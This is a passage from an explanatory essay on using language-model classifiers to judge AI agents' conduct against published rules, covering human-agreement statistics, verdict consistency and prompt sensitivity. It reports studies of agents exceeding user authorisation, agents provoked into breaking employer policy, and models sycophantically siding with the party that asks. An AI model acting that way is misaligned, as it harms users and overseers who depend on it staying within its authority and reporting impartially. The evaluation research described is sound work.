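*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that disagreement of this kind is often not an error. The paper defines ambiguity collapse as a model giving only one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the arguments through which people normally settle what a term means. For example, an Iowa school district asked ChatGPT which of its library books depicted "sex acts", because a state law prohibited such books in school libraries. A yes-or-no answer would conceal that the Bible is a borderline case.

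They direct this argument at He and colleagues in particular. If models disagree in 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity, that is probably because reasonable people disagree too. Making the models agree would hide the moral choice without removing it, which they think could be worse than open disagreement.

In the retailer's case, "political pressure" could mean only threats, or any request from an official about a supplier. A model might adopt the second reading and return "forbidden" with a confident justification, and the trading partners might never learn that the association had not chosen between the two. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that vague wording can keep a group together, as when diplomats draft a clause that states with different interests can all sign. Some retailers may have accepted the rule only because they thought it was about threats, and they could leave the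 association after a verdict based on the broader reading.

One reply is that a classification institution exists to settle such questions. The trading partners can't wait until everybody agrees about politics, because they have to either keep trading with the retailer or stop. Like the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model, they need one answer even if they never agree among themselves.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that people and institutions resolve ambiguity all the time, but they see three differences when a model does it. A model is so easy to consult that its reading spreads to a huge number of cases, people tend to treat its answer as final, and it lacks the recognised procedures and identifiable authors that let people challenge a court's interpretation. These are reasons not to let the model choose the reading of "political pressure" unannounced, in the middle of a case,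 but they don't count against having a single answer. An association can meet most of this objection by debating the two readings, publishing the one it adopts and remaining able to change it later.

A published definition still leaves some doubt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has unclear boundaries. The association can remove the ambiguity by deciding that "political pressure" means threats. The term would remain vague, because it is unclear whether an official who writes that "we will remember who our friends are" is making a threat.

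For such cases, they describe a content moderation process in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy, who may clarify it. A public classifier could likewise return "unclear" when its verdicts differ. Enforcers would then have no verdict to act on until people had decided, so the process suits boycotts that can be delayed.

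### Combining code and a model

An association can combine program code and natural language within a single rule. It can split the rule into clauses, let a program decide those that depend on records, and use a language model for the rest. The rule on political pressure, for example, might have five clauses, with the classifier returning "forbidden" if all five answers are yes, "permitted" if any answer is no, and "unclear" otherwise.

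| Clause | Decided by | Answer in the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| A public official sent the retailer a message that names the supplier | Program, from the message log | Yes |
| The agent dropped the supplier within 90 days | Program, from order records | Yes |
| No court or regulator had found a violation by the supplier | Program, from public registers | Yes |
| The message urged the retailer to drop the supplier for a political reason | Model | Yes |
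| The message's political content was a reason for the agent's decision | Model | Unclear |

The program runs first. Most changes of supplier involve no official, so the program would decide them without the model, and clever wording in the retailer's account could not change the program's answers. In this case, the model would be needed for the fourth and fifth clauses. The complaint about the election makes the fourth fairly easy to judge, but the labour allegation in the same message makes the fifth hard.

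Splitting a rule too finely can make verdicts less consistent. Suppose each enforcer queries the classifier separately, and the model returns "yes" for each clause 90% of the time, independently of its answers on the other clauses. With two such clauses, both of which must be met, the verdict is "forbidden" in 81% of queries, barely above the 80.5% needed to make joining worthwhile in the earlier example with ten enforcers. With three clauses it is 73%, which is too low for the boycott to start.

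A model can also help write the program. Borkakoty and colleagues mention a prototype by Zieliński and colleagues that uses language models to break a policy document into individual obligations and flag those that are too vague to verify. An association could also have a model translate the verifiable obligations into code, which people would test on cases with known answers. Once they approved the program, it would run without the model. Anybody could inspect the code for the model's mistakes before the first dispute, whereas a model that judges each case can make a new mistake every time.

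But the model may also resolve an ambiguity while translating, and the program would then apply that reading to every later case. Under Amazon's policy, items from different orders "should not be included in the same return", but the policy doesn't specify what happens if they are. A program has to handle that case somehow, so a model translating the policy must either ask the drafters or invent a consequence. The association should require the model to list every such gap and let people decide how to fill it.

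Drafters can sometimes replace a clause that needs a model with one that a program can check. They could drop the fifth clause and presume that the message influenced the agent unless the retailer produces a record, dated before the message arrived, that the supplier had failed on price, quality or delivery. A program can check the record's date and compare its figures with the retailer's published standards. If the retailer has no such record, the verdict changes from "unclear" to "forbidden". But a retailer that dropped the supplier purely out of concern for its workers would get the same verdict, and the association's members would have to decide whether to accept that.

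## Checking verdicts against human judgement

In the retailer's case, a language model has to decide whether the official's message was political and whether it influenced the agent. The association needs to know how often the model gets such questions right, but no answer key exists. The usual substitute is to have people judge a sample of cases and compare the model's verdicts with theirs.

### Drawing and labelling the cases

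Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, followed this procedure with customer service agents. The agents handled requests to an airline and a shop in tau2-bench, a public set of test tasks with simulated customers, a database and a written policy for each business. Im ran 2,160 conversations and sorted them into groups, partly by whether automatic evaluators had disagreed about them, then picked 120 for human review, with some from every group. Im weighted each chosen conversation by the number of conversations it represented, so the weighted averages are estimates for all 2,160.

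Im and a colleague who had not worked on the study's design each labelled the 120 conversations separately. They saw the policy, the customer's background, the full conversation and a record of every change to the database, but not the automatic evaluators' verdicts or the benchmark's own answers, which might have influenced them. For each conversation they answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone.

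The two labellers agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of the conversations. They then met once, as planned, and decided that an agent complied if its final result did, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. After relabelling this question separately, they agreed on 74%. They discussed every remaining disagreement, recorded a reason for each final label and preserved the original labels. Im compared the evaluators with the final labels only after this.

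An association that tests a public classifier should recruit annotators from outside its staff. People who drafted a rule may agree about what it means because they share an understanding that is not in the text. Retailers, suppliers and trading partners have only the text. If they often disagree about what it requires, no model can agree with them all, and the association needs to rewrite the rule before testing any model on it.

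### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which the model and the people give the same answer. It is misleading when violations are rare, because a model that always answers "permitted" will agree with people almost every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each side kept its overall share of "violation" answers but distributed them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

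In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose an insurance scheme that pays users when an agent breaks a promise its provider has made. To test the scheme, they needed to know which agent runs contained violations, so they had three leading models label every run and took the majority answer. Two people then labelled 30 of the runs in which an agent did office work in simulated workplace software, and resolved their differences. The models' majority answer matched the people's final answer in 24 of them.

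| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Models: violation | 1 | 2 |
| Models: no violation | 4 | 23 |

The people found violations in 5 of the 30 runs and the models in 3. By chance, both would answer "violation" in 5/30 × 3/30 = 1.7% of runs and "no violation" in 25/30 × 27/30 = 75%, so chance agreement (pₑ) is 76.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.767) / (1 − 0.767), or 0.14. A program that always answered "no violation" would have matched the people in 25 runs, one more than the three models did, but its kappa would have been 0. Before resolving their differences, the two people had agreed in 27 runs, with a kappa of 0.52.

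One rule in these tasks requires an agent to change its approach after more than three identical requests. It is meant for agents stuck in a loop. In one run, an agent reread a document several times around a single edit. The people counted this as a violation and the models did not, perhaps because the people read the rule literally and the models considered its purpose.

Five violations are too few to measure what share the models miss. Finding one of five is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, and if the models had found one more, kappa would have been 0.35. The sample therefore gives little reason to trust the models' labels on the office tasks, though it can't establish that the models are bad at labelling. Hua and colleagues nevertheless used those labels as the standard to measure their own system. On a second benchmark, where violations were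 common, the models' majority verdict matched the human verdict in 27 of 30 runs.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, if nearly all the labels are the same. When Im and the colleague labelled policy compliance again, their raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa fell from 0.32 to 0.31. Both had answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from 49% to 63%. Im therefore also reported Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and rose from 0.32 to 0.60. But AC1 can be misleadingly high. It is 0.74 for the 30 runs in the table, even though the models missed four violations out of five. An operator should publish all four counts, so that others can see which mistakes the model makes.

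### How closely models match people on agents' conduct

Several studies from 2026 compared models with people on what agents may do, and their results range from near-perfect agreement to almost none.

The closest match between model and human verdicts came from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents exceed what the user authorised. Each of its 286 tasks has a list, written in advance, of the specific acts that would do so. In one task, the user asks the agent to consult a forum about a programming error, and the listed act is posting there from the user's account. Claude Opus 5.5 received the full record of what an agent did, with evidence of what had changed in the files and services, and judged whether a listed act had occurred. A person who could not see the model's answers labelled 100 of these records and agreed with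 the model on 97.

Zhang and colleagues do not report kappa for this comparison. It would be about 0.9 if violations made up 19% of the sample, as they did in the study as a whole, and slightly higher if they made up half. But only one person labelled the records, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. In one of the three disagreements, a user asked an AI agent to send a list of show dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent added the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human labeller thought this exceeded the instruction. The model did not, because the listed act was sending the user's entire records, including unreleased recordings and guest lists.

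Agreement can also vary from rule to rule within one study. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that write and manage software. It compared the majority answer of three annotators on 200 instances with the answers of three models from 2025.

| Rule for the agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the files the task requires and no others | 96.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
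| Make no unnecessary changes to the computing environment | 92.5% | 98.0% | 74.0% |
| Do not use excessive computing resources | 93.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| Achieve what the instruction asked for | 72.0% | 68.5% | 70.5% |

All three models did poorly, or close to it, on the last rule. Do and colleagues explain that to judge it, a model has to follow every action through a long log and work out whether the combined result meets the instruction. For the rule on reading files, by contrast, the model had a list of the required files to check against. Gemini and Claude average 88.6% and 87.4%, but each is clearly better on some rules, so an operator should test a model on every rule separately. The figures are raw agreement, and some of these violations were rare for many of the agents, which may inflate the highest figures.

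*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports the weakest agreement with human judgement. It trained a model to pose as a customer and provoke a flight-booking agent into breaking its employer's policies. Programs checked 16 of the 20 policies, and a language model helped to judge the other four. These required the agent to mention premium options, suggest a return flight when one was plausible, obtain the customer's explicit confirmation before changing anything, and keep internal pricing codes secret. Two annotators labelled 208 instances and disagreed about one, for a kappa of 0.985. The model agreed with them on 39.6% of the remaining 207, for a kappa of 0.08.

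Nearly all the model's errors were false alarms. It flagged 159 instances as violations, of which the annotators confirmed 38, and it missed 4. A program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotators on 80% of the instances, twice as often as the model. The model's flags were correct 65% of the time for premium options, 18% for internal pricing, and never for confirmation. The booking agent rarely changed a booking, so the model was probably flagging a missing confirmation when there was nothing to confirm. Repeated calls to the model had agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, so checking consistency alone would not have revealed the problem.

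Both annotators were among the paper's authors, which may partly explain why they agreed so well. Outsiders might have disagreed about when a return flight is "plausible". Even so, the model's poor performance on the confirmation policy is hard to explain as a difference of opinion.

On tau2-bench, Im compared four automatic evaluators with the human labels. Two used GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, one with the policy text and one without. The other two were programs that used the benchmark's reference answers. On policy compliance, the evaluators' weighted agreement with people was between 0.595 and 0.672, below the 0.688 that answering "compliant" every time would have scored. The comparison put the evaluators at a disadvantage because they gave one pass or fail for the whole conversation instead of judging compliance separately. The two annotators also disagreed so often on compliance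 that even a good evaluator could not have matched both.

GPT-4.1-mini erred more clearly on eleven conversations in which the agent changed the database when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a reservation when the policy did not allow it. The model passed all eleven, with or without the policy. One of the programs caught all eleven by checking whether a change had occurred in a task that called for none. Im then tried GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Without the policy it passed six of the eleven, and it wrongly failed 11 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect. With the policy it caught all eleven but wrongly failed 40 of the 55, so adding the rules made the model stricter but no better at separating good conduct from bad.

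These studies differ in their models, rules and samples, so no single cause can account for the spread in their results. But the models did best when they had to decide whether a specified act had occurred and had the records to tell. They did worst when they had to decide whether a policy applied, or whether a long series of actions satisfied it as a whole. The clause about what the official's message urged is fairly close to the kind of question they handled best, while the clause about the agent's reason for dropping the supplier is much further from it.

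An association could make its questions more like those of Zhang and colleagues by listing specific forbidden acts under each general rule. The classifier would then miss any violation not on the list, a drawback Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their own test.

### Moderators and judges as the standard

Content moderation lets us compare models with professionals who apply written policies. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models sorted 1,500 videos by whether advertisers would want to appear beside them. On a score that combines the share of unsuitable videos found with the share of flags that are correct, human moderators reached 0.98 and the best models 0.91, at a small fraction of the cost. The comparison may have favoured the humans, because professional reviewers also produced the reference labels. Much stronger models have since replaced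 those tested.

All these studies count a model's departure from the human answer as an error. Two experiments with judges call that practice into question. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Those researchers had varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the judges, and precedent had little effect. GPT-4o did the opposite, and Posner and Saran could not find a prompt that made it decide more like the judges.

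Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared how GPT-5 and 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied in a lawsuit over a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so about half the time. Each experiment used variations on a single case with settled facts, so neither shows how a model would perform across the range of disputes that a public classifier would receive.

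The model's departure from the judges may be an error. Rules are general, and their drafters can't foresee every case, so part of a judge's work is to notice when following a rule would be unjust. A judge's sympathy may be a response to something important that the rule left out. If the retailer dropped the supplier out of real concern for its workers, a model that ignores this might return a verdict that most trading partners find unfair and may refuse to act on.

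But one can also see it as better rule-following. The retailer accepted a published rule, not the sympathies of whoever judges the case. Sympathy also varies from judge to judge, which makes verdicts harder to predict. On this view, the judges in the second experiment made the errors, and a classifier trained to imitate them would learn the same errors.

The correct verdict depends on whether the classifier is meant to apply the published document or predict a jury's decision. To test whether it applies the document, the operator needs labels from people instructed to do only that, and a label based on sympathy counts as a labelling error. Testing predictions requires the decisions of real juries, and the classifier is wrong if it follows the document when the jury did not. Applying the document seems better for shared enforcement, because trading partners can consult it before a jury has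 met.

The association can still learn from the difference by asking annotators, for each case, whether the rule forbids the conduct and whether other firms ought to stop trading because of it. If they often answer yes to the first and no to the second, the model may be working well and the rule may need an exception.

### When forbidden acts are rare

A classifier that agrees closely with people on a test can still be wrong about most of the acts it flags. Suppose that agents carry out 10,000 acts, of which 1% are forbidden, and that the classifier catches 95% of the forbidden acts and wrongly flags 3% of the permitted ones. It will flag 95 of the 100 forbidden acts and 297 of the 9,900 permitted ones. Only 24% of its 392 flags are correct, so if enforcers acted on every flag, they would boycott about three innocent firms for every guilty one.

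The classifier's raw agreement with perfect human labels would be 97%, but a program that always answered "permitted" would reach 99%. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.1%. Catching more forbidden acts would hardly help, since three out of four flags would be wrong even if the classifier caught all 100.

The base rate, which is the share of cases that are forbidden acts, depends on how cases reach the classifier. The figure of 1% might apply if software submitted every purchase automatically. If trading partners submit only cases that already look suspicious, perhaps 20% are forbidden, and 89% of the same classifier's flags would then be correct. If an operator began with complaints and later moved to automatic screening, the share of correct flags would therefore fall sharply, even though neither the model nor the rules had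 changed.

This problem can go unnoticed if a test contains too many violations. With equal numbers of forbidden and permitted acts, 97% of the same classifier's flags would be correct and kappa would be 0.92, compared with 0.38 among the 10,000 acts. Including extra violations is sensible, because a test may otherwise contain only five, as in the office tasks. But the operator must then weight the results to match the mix of cases it expects to receive, as Im did.

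Measuring a low false alarm rate takes many permitted cases. If a classifier raises no false alarms in n such cases, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. A hundred permitted cases without an error are compatible with a rate of 3%, the rate that produced the 297 wrong flags. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 permitted cases without an error, all labelled by people.

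Missed violations are even harder to find by sampling. In the example, the classifier leaves 9,608 acts unflagged, and only 5 of them are forbidden. If people reviewed 200 of the unflagged acts at random, they would have about a 10% chance of finding a violation. The operator can instead collect violations found in other ways, such as through complaints or court cases, or have people write realistic ones. It can then count how many of these the classifier catches. Invented violations may be easier to catch than real ones, though, because a person who sets out to write a violation tends to make it recognisable.

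## Testing whether the same case gets the same verdict

The retailer's trading partners could receive different verdicts on the same case from one classifier for three reasons. The classifier's output might vary even when the text is identical. The partners might describe the same facts in different words. Or their software might format the question differently, for example by listing "permitted" before "forbidden" or asking for a score from 1 to 5. An operator should measure these effects separately, because each needs a different fix.

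### Counting flips

To measure a flip rate, the operator takes a set of test cases, changes one thing at a time and counts how often the verdict changes. The measured rate depends on the number of runs. Suppose the model returns "forbidden" for a case 95% of the time and "permitted" otherwise. Two runs will disagree 9.5% of the time, but 20 runs will include at least one disagreement 64% of the time. The chance that two runs disagree is the most useful figure for enforcers because it applies directly to two trading partners who each ask once.

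A test of rewording also picks up random variation. If two runs on identical text disagree 4% of the time and two runs on different wordings disagree 10% of the time, wording accounts for about six of the ten points. Running each wording several times and comparing the majority verdicts removes most of the random variation. People also need to check that each rewording keeps the facts the same. An official who "urged" the retailer to drop the supplier did something different from one who "ordered" it to, so a different verdict might be right under a rule about pressure.

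An average flip rate can also hide how the flips are spread across cases. A rate of 5% could mean that every case flips occasionally, or that nine cases in ten never flip and the tenth flips half the time. Enforcers could accept the second situation if they knew which cases were unstable.

### Identical requests

Sampling and rounding can both make a model give different verdicts on identical requests. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured how much verdicts vary when sampling is left on. Three open models, all since replaced by newer ones (Llama 3.1 70B, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B), each judged three times whether summaries were consistent with the articles they summarised. The models' agreement with themselves was 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can compare more than two sets of answers. When the models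 had to pick the better of two chatbot conversations or declare a tie, even Qwen3, the steadiest, gave the same answer in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

Turning sampling off (temperature zero) lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in the summary test, while taking the majority of three sampled runs raised it by between one and three points. Another option is a fixed seed, which starts the random draws from the same number each time, so identical probabilities produce identical text. Both methods can make a doubtful verdict look firm. If the model gives "forbidden" a probability of 51%, it returns "forbidden" every time at temperature zero, and with a fixed seed it repeats the result of a single draw.

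Neither setting affects rounding, so neither makes a commercial service fully repeatable. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, encountered this problem while trying to study whether a model can tell from part of a solution that the answer will be right. They set in advance how consistent the model had to be for the study to go ahead. They tried two designs, using 52,988 requests in total, and both failed the consistency check.

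Zhu and Zhang sent the model Qwen3.7-plus 100 requests, each asking it to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, and repeated the byte-identical requests a day later. The full ranking matched in 78 cases and the top choice in 95. A verdict is more like the top choice than the full ranking, which changes if any two solutions swap places. Later repeats showed that the delay did not cause the mismatches, since the median match was 80.5% between rounds on the same day and 80.0% between rounds on different days. Trading partners would therefore not get more consistent verdicts by all asking on the same afternoon.

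When the same 100 requests were repeated on the same day, the median match rate was 74% for Mistral Small, 77.5% for Qwen3.7-plus, 85% for GPT-4.1 and 88% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-4.1 is an old model, while the DeepSeek and Qwen models date from 2026. Some services return a code that identifies the server's configuration, but about 12% of DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its code stayed constant.

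Batch-invariant computation, the fix that gave Thinking Machines 1,000 identical texts, did not always produce identical rankings when Zhu and Zhang tested it with an open model on a dedicated server. Excluding malformed replies, rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server had no other work, but only 89.3% when it was handling eight other streams of requests. An operator who relies on this fix should test it under realistic load.

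In Zhu and Zhang's other design, the model answered with a single letter at temperature zero, and they compared the probability of "correct" between repeats. It typically moved by 0.007, and never by more than 0.167. Variation of this size would not change the verdict in most cases. Even the largest change would not have changed a verdict at 70%, though one at 51% could easily have flipped.

But the model in that test did not write out any reasoning first, and a small difference can grow as a model reasons. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) reran a US judge's experiment with ChatGPT. The judge had asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts. The judge got a yes, but the rerun got a no. With GPT-3.5, the answer varied with phrases in the definition that had nothing to do with trampolines. If the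 definition happened to end its list of examples with "other features", the model was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it. If the definition used the phrase "ordinary meaning", the model tended to exclude the trampoline.

### The same facts in other words

A model that always gives the same verdict on identical text can still change its verdict when someone rewords a sentence. It computes its probabilities from every word in the text, so changing any word shifts them slightly, which can change the verdict in a close case.

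Grimmelman and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. When GPT-3.5 answered in the form "the ___ filing", "first" was twice as likely as "second". When it answered in the form "the date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first". An operator who removed all randomness would get the same phrasing every time, but would have no reason to prefer its answer to the other's.

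The best-known test of rewording is Jonathan Choi's *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). Choi took five legal questions from earlier work that had recommended language models for interpreting contracts, and generated 2,000 paraphrases of each, compared with 20 in the earlier work. The answers depended considerably on the wording, across several models, training methods and ways of extracting answers. The study can't be used to estimate how often rewording would change the verdict in an ordinary case, because it used only five questions and all five had already been disputed in court. But with so many paraphrases, the result can't be explained by the choice of a few unlucky wordings.

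The rules given to the model can change as well as the case. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made trivial edits to the instructions for models that rate texts. They added typing errors, inserted line breaks or replaced five words with synonyms. To separate the effect of the edits from real differences between the texts, they borrowed a model from educational testing:

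P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the quality of the text, βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving at least score k, and α measures how sharply the judge distinguishes quality. Each version of the instructions gets its own α and β, but a text's θ stays the same across versions. If α is 2, θ is 1, and β₄ is 0.5, the text has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typing error in the instructions raises β₄ to 1, the same text's chance falls to 50%.

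The researchers then calculated how much the spread of quality among texts with the same score varied between versions of the instructions, and accepted a variation below 0.1. None of the seven models met both this standard and a second one for measurement error on every criterion. In ratings of the fluency of summaries, the variation was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The other models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models. Newer versions have superseded all seven.

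More detailed instructions usually reduced variation. When GPT-4o rated how natural a conversation sounded, they cut its variation from 0.28 to 0.10, and having it reason before rating cut that to 0.01. With GPT-4o-mini, however, adding the reasoning step increased variation on all five criteria. An operator should therefore test the reasoning step on the model it intends to use.

Greater consistency also does not necessarily make verdicts better. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the instructions for five model judges and collected almost 130,000 judgements. The clearer instructions made the models agree more with each other, but no more with people.

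### Answer order, labels and scales

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how the form of a question affects a model's answers about 138 insurance disputes. In one version of the trampoline case, the model must decide whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covers the job. They asked each question in nine ways. Some wordings asked whether the contractor was covered, with the options ordered "yes or no" or "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, added a "not", or offered options A and B in either order.

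The test covered 15 models and 138 disputes, making 2,070 combinations. The model reached the same conclusion under all nine forms of the question in only nine of these. Some forms, such as asking whether one disagrees that somebody is *not* covered, would confuse people too. But even without the four most troublesome forms, a model's conclusions all agreed only a third of the time. Part of the reason is that some models' answers hardly depended on the case. Three gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

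The researchers also had answers from more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 for each dispute. GPT-4's answers came closest to theirs. With the plain question, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in the share of people who considered the loss covered. The probabilities also predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% is slightly inflated because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off.

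These results are weak evidence about current models. The researchers chose models with little training beyond predicting text, and read the verdict from the probabilities of the first word. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring of this kind, and shrinks when another model judges the whole answer. Purushothama and colleagues, however, compared their method with reading the answers by hand and considered theirs more robust. GPT-4, the most capable model in the test, was also much more consistent than the rest, giving the same answer to at least eight of the nine forms in 68 of the 138 disputes.

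Labels can matter as much as order. In an early version of Zhu and Zhang's study, the model answered "A" if a solution looked correct and "B" if it did not. When they swapped the letters, the model's ranking of the solutions tended to reverse. They corrected for this by asking every question both ways and averaging the results. An operator could do the same with "permitted" and "forbidden".

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested five models at temperature zero on decisions about hiring, aid and other matters. In more than 40,000 requests, the models rated candidates, made decisions about them or ranked them. The choice among these methods affected the results about as much as the demographic bias that such audits try to detect. Choi, Park and colleagues also found that a five-point scale separated real differences from measurement error better than a three-point scale, but that a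 seven-point scale brought no consistent gain over five.

An operator can use one format throughout so that enforcers don't disagree because of the format. But a verdict that would reverse if the options swapped places is a poor basis for a boycott. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so an operator would have to repeat the tests on whichever model it chose.

### Human judges and purpose-built systems

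A defender of the classifier can reply that human judges vary too. In Posner and Saran's car accident case, the federal judges split about evenly, while GPT-5 never varied. People also differ by group. Posner and Saran note that in the earlier war crimes case, students decided more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

Experts outside the courts also disagree. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which experts rating summaries reached a kappa of only 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second. These figures measure agreement between different people, whereas a repeated run compares a model with itself. The benchmarks Haldar and Hockenmaier examined have no data on how often one person would answer differently when asked again.

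Hard cases may account for much of the variation in both. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) took its 500 questions from US decisions in which the judges on a panel disagreed about who should win. It asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, all now outdated, each question 20 times with identical wording and at temperature zero. It would be odd to demand more certainty from a model than the law provides. But unlike separate queries to a model, a divided panel still issues one decision that binds both sides.

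Another reply is to use a different kind of system. Kieffaber (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accepts Jonathan Choi's criticism of language models and presents Arbitrus, which its makers describe as a different type of classifier. They gave it a smaller version of Choi's test and reported perfect consistency across all the rewordings. Because they have a commercial interest in Arbitrus, somebody independent should repeat the test. The makers would also need to show that Arbitrus gives different verdicts when relevant facts differ, and that those verdicts are right.

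Kieffaber argues that a judge's highest purpose is "amendable consistency", meaning that the same case gets the same answer until somebody changes the rule. This suits shared enforcement rather well, because the association can correct a bad rule openly.

### A protocol for the retailer's case

The association can remove much of the variation before the model runs by collecting the facts separately on an intake form, with no room for a summary of the whole affair. Without the form, one trading partner might write that the retailer "gave in to a politician" and another that it "responded to concerns about workers".

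| Field | Entry in the retailer's case |
|---|---|
| Rule | The rule against political pressure, with its version number |
| Message | The official's full text, with sender, date and time |
| Conduct | The date of the last order and the date the agent dropped the supplier |
| Agent's recorded reasons | Extracts from the retailer's logs |
| Findings against the supplier | None by any court or regulator |
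| Disputed facts | Each side's account and evidence |

A program then places the entries in a standard text. The text should say "the retailer" and "the supplier" instead of names, because names can influence a model. In the divorce case, swapping the spouses' names changed how often GPT-4 committed to an answer straight away. If long logs need summarising, a model can draft the summary, but both parties should be able to correct it. The operator then freezes the text and gives it a case number, which trading partners look up instead of writing their own descriptions. The form could still contain wording that favours one side, so this needs a separate test.

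Next, the operator runs the case 20 times, twice for each combination of five approved wordings of the standard text and two orders of the possible verdicts. It publishes "forbidden" or "permitted" only if at least 18 runs agree, and otherwise publishes "unclear". The table assumes that the runs are independent and that each returns either "forbidden" or "permitted".

| Chance that one run returns "forbidden" | Two single runs disagree | Operator publishes "forbidden" | Operator publishes "unclear" |
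|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 68% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 21% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

Under this rule, two sets of 20 runs almost never produce opposite verdicts, but one set can give "forbidden" and the other "unclear". This would happen 44% of the time if each run had a 0.9 chance of answering "forbidden". The operator should therefore run only one official set per case and keep every result. The number of runs and the rule for combining them should be fixed beforehand, as Zhu and Zhang recommend. Rerunning a case until the answers agree would hide the doubt that the runs are meant to reveal. If the software can't read an output, that run should count as one that did not agree.

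Running the same case repeatedly need not cost much. The judgements in *Agreement Without Alignment* cost about $237 in total, or less than a fifth of a cent each. At that price, 20 runs would cost about four cents. A stronger model that reasons at length would cost more.

The operator should publish the split of verdicts for each case, such as 19 to 1, and how often verdicts flip when a standing set of test cases is repeated, reworded or reformatted. It should report routine and close cases separately, because adding easy cases lowers the average flip rate without making verdicts on hard cases more consistent. It should measure these rates before promising the association's members a level of consistency. Zhu and Zhang required 99% of rankings to match, but a pilot costing about three yuan later showed that the services they were using could not reach that level.

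The runs in the retailer's case would probably split over whether the message influenced the agent. The verdict would then be "unclear", and the operator should publish which clause caused the split, so that the retailer knows what evidence is missing. A log showing that the agent had planned to drop the supplier before the official wrote might settle the question. The operator would add the log to the form, issue a new version of the case and repeat all 20 runs.

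## Testing whether the verdict favours the party that asks

A frozen text with a case number removes differences that come from careless description, but it doesn't help if the retailer and the supplier ask the model in separate conversations and the model favours whoever is asking. The retailer could then show its trading partners a verdict of "permitted" and the supplier could show them "forbidden". If five of the ten partners in the earlier example rely on each verdict, at most five will join the boycott, which needs eight.

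### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the person it is answering, can arise without anyone intending it. After teaching a model to predict text, developers usually show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. If people choose agreeable answers slightly more often than those answers deserve, the training rewards agreement.

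Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, found signs of this in the training data. Among answers to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings or point of view, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred answers also hedged more often. These gaps are small and don't prove that the data caused any particular model's behaviour, but a model trained on many thousands of such comparisons can learn a slight preference.

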